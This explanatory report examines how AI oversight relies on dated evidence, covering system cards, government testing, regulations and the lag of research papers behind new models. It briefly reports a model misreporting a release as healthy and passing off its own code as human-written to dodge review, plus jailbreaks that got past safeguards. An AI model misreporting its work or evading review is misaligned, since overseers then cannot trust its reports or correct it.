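# Oversight of AI that relies on evidence about the previous model generation

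## What evidence about an AI model is, and how it falls out of date

Oversight of artificial intelligence means deciding whether people may sell, buy or use an AI model, and on what conditions. Regulators, legislators, auditors and the purchasing departments of hospitals and banks all do this work. Most of them never test a model themselves. Instead, they read developers' accounts of their own tests, results from government laboratories, auditors' findings, research papers, accident reports and counts of users. These records all describe a model as it was at some earlier date. Developers often change or replace their models within months, so an overseer may well be judging the current model on evidence about an earlier one.

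An American case from 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. On 29 April the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. They sent one of their first letters to Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor offered a model reportedly built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) mostly quotes passages about the copying of American models, but the chairmen also cited "federal testing" in which leading Chinese models echoed Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones did.

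The chairmen did not name the test. One published evaluation that fits is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. If this was the test the chairmen meant, its results had been public for seven months when the investigation opened, and they covered no Moonshot model. DeepSeek had also begun a new generation by then. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) dates the release of DeepSeek's V4 Preview to 24 April, five days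 before the investigation opened. This does not show that the chairmen were wrong, and the newer models may well echo the same narratives, but somebody would have to test them to find out.

### A model, its names and the product around it

A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its release is the date the developer makes it available to outside users. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, alter it and keep it permanently. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A model generation consists of a developer's models between one major release and the next. A model is superseded once its developer releases a successor, though people may go on using it for years. Open-weight copies are especially hard to trace. After a seven-month investigation,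 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

An overseer usually knows a model only by its name, and some names identify the weights more precisely than others. A snapshot is a name meant to keep referring to the same version, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which carries its release date of 28 May. An alias is a name that the provider redirects to newer models. Labels such as ChatGPT or Copilot are vaguer still because they name products. Iacono audited 40 research records from the year to July 2026 and found a dated snapshot, or something equally precise, in only seven. He picked the records by hand for variety, so the share is weak evidence about research in general, but it shows how easily this information goes missing.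 Even a precise name can leave doubt about which model answered. Anthropic has reported that it may route requests for Claude Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8, when they trigger a safeguard. A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing its name (version drift), or replace, redirect or retire the model that the name stood for (product drift).

The product is everything the user interacts with: the model, its instructions, tools, filters, spending limits and any people who check its work. In October 2025, for example, Utah agreed to a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients first prove their identity and photograph the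 old label or pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and passes the case to a Utah-licensed provider if it finds a more recent prescription. It may renew only the drugs on an agreed list.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an update published about three months after the pilot launched. Outside testers who tried to misuse the AI had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. A licensed practitioner also still had to authorize every request. Both findings can be right, since the testers were looking at hostile use and the office at ordinary use within the guardrails. They can also go out of date separately. Doctronic could replace the underlying model and keep the guardrails,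 or the pilot could move to a phase with less human review while the model stays the same. An overseer who records only the model's name will miss the second change.

### Who produces the evidence, and who relies on it

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports, including model cards and system cards (published accounts of a model's tests, limits and safeguards) | The developer | Regulators, buyers, researchers |
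| Government tests | Public bodies such as CAISI | Legislators, agencies, sometimes the developer before release |
| Audits | Outside firms or specialist testers | Regulators, company boards, buyers |
| Research papers | Universities, hospitals, companies | Professional bodies, regulators, other researchers |
| Incident records | Developers, users, injured parties, journalists | Regulators, insurers, security teams |
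| Usage statistics | Developers, platforms, market researchers | Legislators, competition authorities, investors |

These categories can overlap. Doctronic's application to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study looks like a research paper, but it is also a developer report, because its listed authors include Matt Pavelle, the chief executive who signed the agreement for Doctronic. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) dates the study's release to July 2025, about three months before the signing. Medical Economics (2026) reported that, according to Utah officials, the analysis helped inform their decision to proceed. The study had a weakness that would have been present on the day it came out, because it tested the AI on diagnosing new complaints,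 which is different work from renewing old prescriptions, the task in Utah.

Incident records and usage statistics need to be read differently. Utah's office had received no report of a serious safety incident after three months. That is reassuring about a pilot in which a practitioner authorizes each request, but much less informative about the later phases. Usage figures indicate how many people a fault could reach. The House chairmen cited estimates that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Because usage can change that quickly, these figures need dates as much as test scores do.

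### Where the delay arises

Between a model's release and a decision about it lie three intervals: from release to measurement, from measurement to publication, and from publication to decision. Model age is the time since the model's release, and at the decision it is the sum of all three. (Iacono stops the clock at publication.) Evidence age is the time from the measurement to the decision that relies on it:

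model age at decision = (release to measurement) + (measurement to publication) + (publication to decision)

evidence age = (measurement to publication) + (publication to decision)

The reporting delay, the time before a result becomes available to the overseer, is the interval from measurement to publication, unless the overseer receives the result privately before then. The interval from release to measurement can be negative, because some models are evaluated before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists five companies that have agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before public release.

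The DeepSeek case illustrates the calculation, again assuming the chairmen had the NIST evaluation in mind. R1-0528 is the useful model to follow because NIST's security findings centre on it.

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1-0528 | 0 |
| Not stated | CAISI tests it | 0 to 125 |
| 30 September 2025 | NIST publishes the results | 125 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 Preview | 331 |
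| 29 April 2026 | The chairmen open their investigation | 336 |

The model was 336 days old at the time of the decision. The evidence was between 211 and 336 days old, but its exact age is unclear because NIST's announcement gives no test dates. It was probably closer to 211 days, since NIST described the evaluation as a response to the federal AI Action Plan, which came out in July 2025. Including the test dates in the announcement would have removed this uncertainty of up to four months.

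Of the 336 days, 211 passed after publication. If CAISI had tested the model and published the results on the model's first day, the public would have had them 125 days sooner, but they would have been even older by the end of April. At that point, only a search for newer results or a new test could have helped. For academic papers, much of the delay comes before publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a survey of 1,845 publications comparing language models, reports a median of 474 days from model release to online publication.

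### Old, superseded and false

Three criticisms of evidence about an AI model sound similar, but each can apply without the others and needs a different check. Evidence is old when much time has passed since the measurement. It concerns a superseded model when the same developer has released a successor. A claim based on the evidence is false when it no longer matches the world, regardless of when the test was done.

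Suppose a hospital downloaded an open-weight model two years ago, and the developer has released nothing since. If someone measured the model's error rate on a fixed set of questions back then, the model should still make errors at about the same rate when run in the same way on the same questions, because the file has not changed.

An AI model can be superseded the day after a laboratory finishes testing it. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 63 days later, on 21 July. If a laboratory had finished testing the earlier model on 20 July, its evidence would have been one day old when the newer model came out. The results would still have been true of Gemini 3.5 Flash and useful to customers who had not yet switched.

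A claim about a model can also become false when the evidence is recent and no newer model has replaced it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable the model for all customers. Someone who confirmed that morning that customers could use Fable 5 would have been wrong by night. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which made the claim true again.

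The more broadly a claim about AI models is worded, the more easily a new release can make it false. NIST found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals. That finding remains true of R1-0528 under that test. The claim that DeepSeek's models comply with malicious requests is about its current models, so each new DeepSeek release can overturn it. The claim that Chinese models trail American ones is broader still, and a company that NIST never tested can make it false. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland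 Security and House Select Committee on China concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity.

Iacono concludes that researchers should update claims one by one instead of treating a whole paper as current or expired. He expects that rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do will go out of date quickly, and that findings about trust or working habits will last longer. This ordering is plausible, but he proposes it without having tested it against actual decisions.

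### The laws and commitments behind the evidence

Several rules oblige or encourage companies to produce such evidence. CSIS found four duties common to the frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Developers perform all four, so much of the evidence comes from the companies being overseen. The American state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) concern only very large harms, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Party propaganda in a chatbot's answers or one wrongly renewed prescription would fall far below those thresholds.

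- The EU AI Act covers AI systems generally and has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks; those duties apply now, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026.
- The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance, already in use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models that pose systemic risk, safety and security.
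- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and leaves outside audits optional.
- New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large frontier developers; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory independent audits to the same basic model. It is law but likewise takes effect in 2027.
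- New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion, and requires an independent audit for bias.
- The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of commitments by six technology companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

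## Safety reports and government tests at the time of release

The developer's safety report and any government test from before the launch are usually the most recent evidence an overseer can get about a new model. The report can still describe a different version from the one customers use, because developers run many of their tests before the model is finished and keep adjusting its safeguards after release.

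### Checking a release-day report

To find out whether such a report concerns the released model, an overseer needs to establish four things:

1. When the model came out. Many launches come in stages, so note both the day the first outsiders got access and the day the users in question did.
2. When the developer published the report, and when it revised it.
3. Which version the developer tested. Important results sometimes come from an earlier version, or from one without its safeguards.
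4. What the developer has changed since, in the model or in its safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the date on its *System Card* (2026). The card covers two products built on the same weights: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and went only to vetted partners. The results come from the final snapshots unless the card notes otherwise. Important exceptions include the expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model), the trials with human participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons. For these, Anthropic used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse. It said it had not directly compared that version with the final one, but expected the dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. They probably were, but a reviewer who relies on these results also relies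 on that expectation and should record it.

The safeguards changed almost at once. On 11 June Anthropic began having an older Claude model answer requests to Fable 5 for help building a frontier model, and updated the card to match. A larger change followed the government's order of 12 June, which came after officials learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and relaunched Fable 5 with it on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The card as revised on 25 June predates this classifier, so in July it still described the earlier cybersecurity safeguards.

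GPT-5.6 is harder to check, because for a time one name covered two versions. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while people using ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, distinguishes the two by month. A buyer who knows only that the staff use "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to ask which product they use to know which card applies. The test settings also matter, because OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning effort on offer, to reflect most everyday use, and capabilities at the highest. It also ran its tests for forbidden content without the filters used in the live service.

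Even a system card published on release day can contain evidence from the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, includes a forecast of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's content rules. To make it, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the replies automatically. It predicted, for example, about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The forecast relies on requests that people made to GPT-5.5, and they may ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with that model's actual record, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. It could not check the forecast it made before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed the method too much.

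### Late and missing reports in 2025

In early 2025, overseers often had no report at all when a model came out. At the beginning of February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and it published the system card about three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, and Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a six-page model card followed three weeks later.

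Google had labelled the release experimental, and then a "preview". It promised a fuller technical report with the final version, and called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the card might be late and meagre because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them and decided to hold the results until every user had access. The first explanation would be much more worrying, and outsiders could not tell which was true. Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family", because a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model.

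OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models beat it on many benchmarks. A weaker model may add little risk if its developer has tested its strongest models thoroughly, but a model that is weaker on most benchmarks can still be better at something dangerous. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found certain risks below the company's threshold. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether those risks exceeded the threshold in GPT-4.1.

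In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed in 2024. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted the company to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable, count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, name the outside testers, and give the exact testing timelines. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5. The longer report on Gemini 2.5 had come out in late June, three months after the model's launch.

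The lawmakers' definition of deployment would help most, because a company that is allowed to call a public launch a preview can set its own deadline. Testing timelines would help nearly as much, because readers could tell exactly when the evidence was gathered.

### The main releases of 2026

The dates for 2026 look better, at least for the two American developers whose records are easiest to trace. OpenAI published a card with the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and a full card in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access by the next day. Anthropic prints a date on the cover of each card, as on its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.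 A cover date does not prove that the model came out that day, so the table leaves those release dates open.

| Model | First outside access | Safety report | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Preview (Chinese, open-weight) | 24 April | Unconfirmed | Whether anyone outside DeepSeek has tested it |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Unconfirmed | Gemini 3.6 Flash followed on 21 July |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 June | Card revised 11 and 25 June; new classifier 1 July |
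| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, limited preview | 26 June (preview); 9 July (full) | Card extended 3 August; second version in ChatGPT from 6 August |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Unconfirmed | 30 June | Upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unconfirmed | 24 July | Anthropic judged its risk partly by comparison with Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unconfirmed | 1 September | Two sets of safeguards on one model |
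| GPT-6 Astra | By 4 September, in stages | 3 September | Card revised 9 September |

"Unconfirmed" means that an overseer would still have to find the date, not that the developer published nothing. Where both dates are known, the report appeared within about a day of the release. In those cases, the reader's main task is to follow what changed afterwards.

When the developer of an open-weight model publishes little about safety, outsiders may have to test the model after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's R1-0528. They can download the same file as everyone else, which can remove any doubt about which version they tested.

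### What the rules require on release day

Measure 7.7 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires a company that has signed the Code to give the Commission's AI Office access to a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay.

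In the interim report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that would stop being true, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks, such as a new training technique. It need not include the test results or the reports of outside evaluators, so for about three weeks the regulator may have the company's reasoning without the measurements behind it. The extra time applies only to the report, since the company must complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

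If Anthropic had taken all 15 business days to submit its full report on Fable 5, the regulator would have received the measurements on 30 June. By then the first crisis was over, as the US government lifted the export controls that day, having imposed them on 12 June. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card also took three weeks, but the Code would have required Google to send the AI Office an interim report immediately.

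The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and a hospital or bank may never see all of it. The duty also covers few companies. The Code's chairs wrote that they had assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon meet the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Because a summary is enough, a company could meet the deadline with a thin report. The law's effect will also depend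 heavily on how officials interpret "substantially modified", since a new classifier can change what users get without any change to the weights. New York's RAISE Act will soon add similar duties.

### Government tests before release

Government testers may receive versions of a model that the public never gets. When Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, the center planned to examine versions with the guardrails removed, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. Results from such a version indicate what the weights can do if the safeguards fail, and they hold for as long as the weights stay the same, while a test of the safeguards can go out of date when a new classifier is introduced. CAISI has also tested safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had examined both the old and the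 new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong.

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic cooperated substantially on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its card includes the institute's tests of hacking ability, the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Later in the year, the arrangement looked less secure. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute did publish cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1 December, 89 days after the date on the model's card.

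In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers only models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and it rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

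Officials intervened twice that month, before the new framework existed. They acted on Fable 5 three days after its launch and on GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the GPT-5.6 request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices wanted OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the preview card that it would continue testing during the preview.

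The EU Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of adequate time for evaluating a model. The American limit of 30 calendar days comes to about the same, but it is a maximum and a developer may offer less. The periods that outsiders can reconstruct from 2026 are shorter:

| Period | Calendar days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code's example for testing | 28 | 20 |
| Maximum government access under the US order | 30 | about 21 |
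| Fable 5: from export controls to their removal | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6: from limited preview to full card | 13 | 9 |

Neither of the last two rows measures a complete test of a new model. The 18 days for Fable 5 included the time Anthropic needed to build the new classifier, so CAISI had fewer than 12 weekdays to test it, though testing a classifier is a much smaller job than testing a whole model. The White House had already been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities before 26 June. The figures therefore suggest hurried work on the last changes before each release, but they don't show how long the government had spent on the models by then.

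Other overseers learn little from these tests. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

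Publishing a hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it, but secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from the developers, assess the standards. For now, a bank that hears the government has tested a model does not know what the test measured or how the model did.

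### Models in use inside the company

Most reporting duties apply from a model's release, but developers' own staff often use the model before then. Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that it had used the model extensively before release. The card describes failures during that work, including one in which the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly and another in which it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Such evidence is valuable because it comes from real tasks, but the public could not read it until 9 June, after the period of purely internal use had ended.

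The rules cover this period mostly by requiring reports to officials. Companies that have signed the EU Code must run lighter tests at set points during development, and their safety frameworks must include an estimate of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their earlier models. Each Model Report must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the following six months. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could start using a model internally and replace it with a better one between two summaries.

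Delaying a release can widen this gap. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay makes customers safer if the company uses the time well. But if its staff use the model in the meantime, outsiders will wait at least six weeks longer for a report on a system already in use. The date internal use began therefore matters as much as the release date to anyone overseeing the developer as a whole.

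### Whether to insist on a report at release

The best reason to require a report on release day is that the risk begins then. Misuse can start within hours, and many customers choose a model in its first weeks. A report published a month later is too late to inform those decisions or, for an open-weight model, to stop people from copying the weights.

The developer chooses the release date and can move it if the tests need longer, so a reporting deadline need not rush them. The pressure to hurry comes mainly from competition. Axios described American laboratories racing both each other and increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. A reporting deadline may well rush the writing, though. On 25 June Anthropic had to correct its card for Fable 5, where the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body, and the grading of one benchmark was described incorrectly. The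 errors were small, and readers could find them because Anthropic listed each correction with its date. A developer that has not finished a test by release day can likewise say so and add the result later.

Thin reports are a more serious problem, because a company can meet a deadline with a six-page report. Long reports can also be hard to verify. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, yet *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. A rule about content would help more than one about length. The EU Code already requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and to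 show how scores compare across versions of the model. If companies published the same material, other overseers could check which version a result came from.

Developers and their allies object most strongly to delay. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported a warning from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut the country in its race with rivals. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users. These objections to government control over releases are reasonable, but they have less force against a duty to publish. The delays in 2026 came from an export order, a White House request and Anthropic's own doubts about its safeguards, and the companies involved were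 already publishing their cards on time.

When a model is released without its safety report, buyers have a simpler remedy than regulators because they can wait for it. A hospital loses little by waiting three weeks, and by then it may also know whether the developer has had to change the safeguards.

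## How old the models in published research are

Independent researchers can check a developer's claims about its model, but their papers usually come out long after the model does. Four studies from 2026 tried to measure this delay.

In the largest study, *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the frontier, meaning the best model publicly available on the date of the test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 at 150.

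The other three measured the time since the model's release. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research. *When Technology Outruns Science* and Iacono's audit drew on a wider range of fields.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 papers, of which 12,668 had an ECI score | ECI points behind the frontier at the time of the test | Median 10.45 |
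| *When Technology Outruns Science* | 1,845 publications | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 474 (about 16 months) |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records | Quarters from the newest model's release to publication | Mean 6.08 (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Iacono | 40 records | Days from the newest model's release to publication | Median 281 (about 9 months); 395 for journals, 56 for preprints |

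### Why the figures differ

A recent model can still be much less capable than the best one available. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so they are equally old, but Sonnet scores lower on the ECI. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median gap was 12.63 ECI points, which is the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the pair in 2,588 of these papers. Weaker models are usually cheaper, which may explain many of these choices, though the audit did not test that.

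The ECI figure also depends heavily on assumed dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available to the audit in full text gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is roughly the median time from submission to publication. This leaves no time for analysis and writing before submission, so many tests must have happened earlier, when the frontier was lower. If the true interval is a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points.

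Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure can't be applied directly to all the papers, because the full texts came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and 2024 papers had an unusually small gap. But it is another reason to think 10.45 is too high.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 papers the main model was just "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo in their audit. The median fell to 7.49 when they left out every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT", and to 2.21 when they instead assumed the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT. They also checked 189 papers whose full text named the model, and found that their usual assumption had exaggerated the gap in 119 and never understated it. The median stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, so researchers tend to test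 models behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The three calendar studies agree better than the table suggests. A minority of very old models raises the mean that Bin Tareaf and colleagues report, and the 18-month figure covers only the latest quarter. In the health-related part of *When Technology Outruns Science*, the median was 14.2 months and the mean was 16. Iacono's lower figure comes from a small, hand-picked sample, over a third of which was preprints (papers posted online before peer review). His 14 preprints had a median model age of 56 days, compared with 218 days for the 143 preprints in the larger study. An overseer who knows nothing else about a journal article can reasonably assume that its newest model was well over a year old at publication.

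### Where the delay builds up

Most of the delay occurs before a journal receives the manuscript. *When Technology Outruns Science* could separate the time before and after receipt for 545 journal articles. At the median, the newest model in an article was already 299 days old when the manuscript arrived, and peer review and publication took another 137 days. If journals halved the time from receipt to publication, articles would come out only about ten weeks sooner. Of the articles published after their model had a successor, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out.

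Preprints avoid the wait for review, and their models were also about 109 days younger at posting than those in journal manuscripts at submission, after adjustment for the year and how the study had found each paper. The difference was no longer statistically significant after more controls were added. A recent preprint can still contain old evidence. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

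Randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence about effects on patients, lag much further behind. The median trial in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' sample tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. They attribute the longer lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. In 62% of the trials, the model came from a family with no new release after 2023. In the 22 trials that tested models from families still in development, the lag was about the same as in other kinds of study.

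This argument is weaker than it looks because a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was new, and published two years later would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even if the delay came entirely from the length of the trial. Either way, the paper's suggestion to design trials so that the team can switch to a newer model along the way still holds.

### Whether the gap is widening

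Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the capability gap grows by 4.07 ECI points a year, but the growth was not steady. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, when many researchers were testing GPT-3.5 although GPT-4 was out. It dropped to 2.21 in 2024, probably because many had switched to GPT-4 while it was still near the frontier, and then rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards.

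In the medical literature, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that some rise was inevitable. If everyone had gone on testing GPT-3.5, the lag would have grown by one quarter every quarter, without anyone changing their habits. A fair comparison therefore needs a null model, an estimate of what would have happened if researchers had never moved to newer families. The authors kept each family's share of the papers as it was in 2023 and let only the lag within each family change. Under that assumption, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, growing by 0.753 per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329:

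share of the ageing that researchers avoided = 1 − (0.329 / 0.753) ≈ 56%

Researchers did move to newer models, then, but at only a little more than half the pace needed to stop the lag from growing.

The yearly median model ages in *When Technology Outruns Science* are different: 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because models released in late 2022 could not yet be very old. The levelling off since 2025 also appears when only papers from the study's own searches are counted, so the change in how the study found papers probably did not cause it.

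These results are compatible because a growing group of very old models raises a mean but hardly affects a median. The median levelled off, but the 90th percentile of model age rose from 996 to 1,295 days between 2025 and 2026. Newer models also replace older ones faster, so a model of the same age in days can be more releases behind. In 2026, 97% of the publications appeared after the release of a successor to their newest model, up from 69% in 2023. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) reports a related pattern in more than 108,000 papers citing 62 models, with the period in which scientists actively used a model becoming 23% shorter with each later release year.

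### From ECI points to months

Epoch AI, which maintains the index, estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate:

months behind = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

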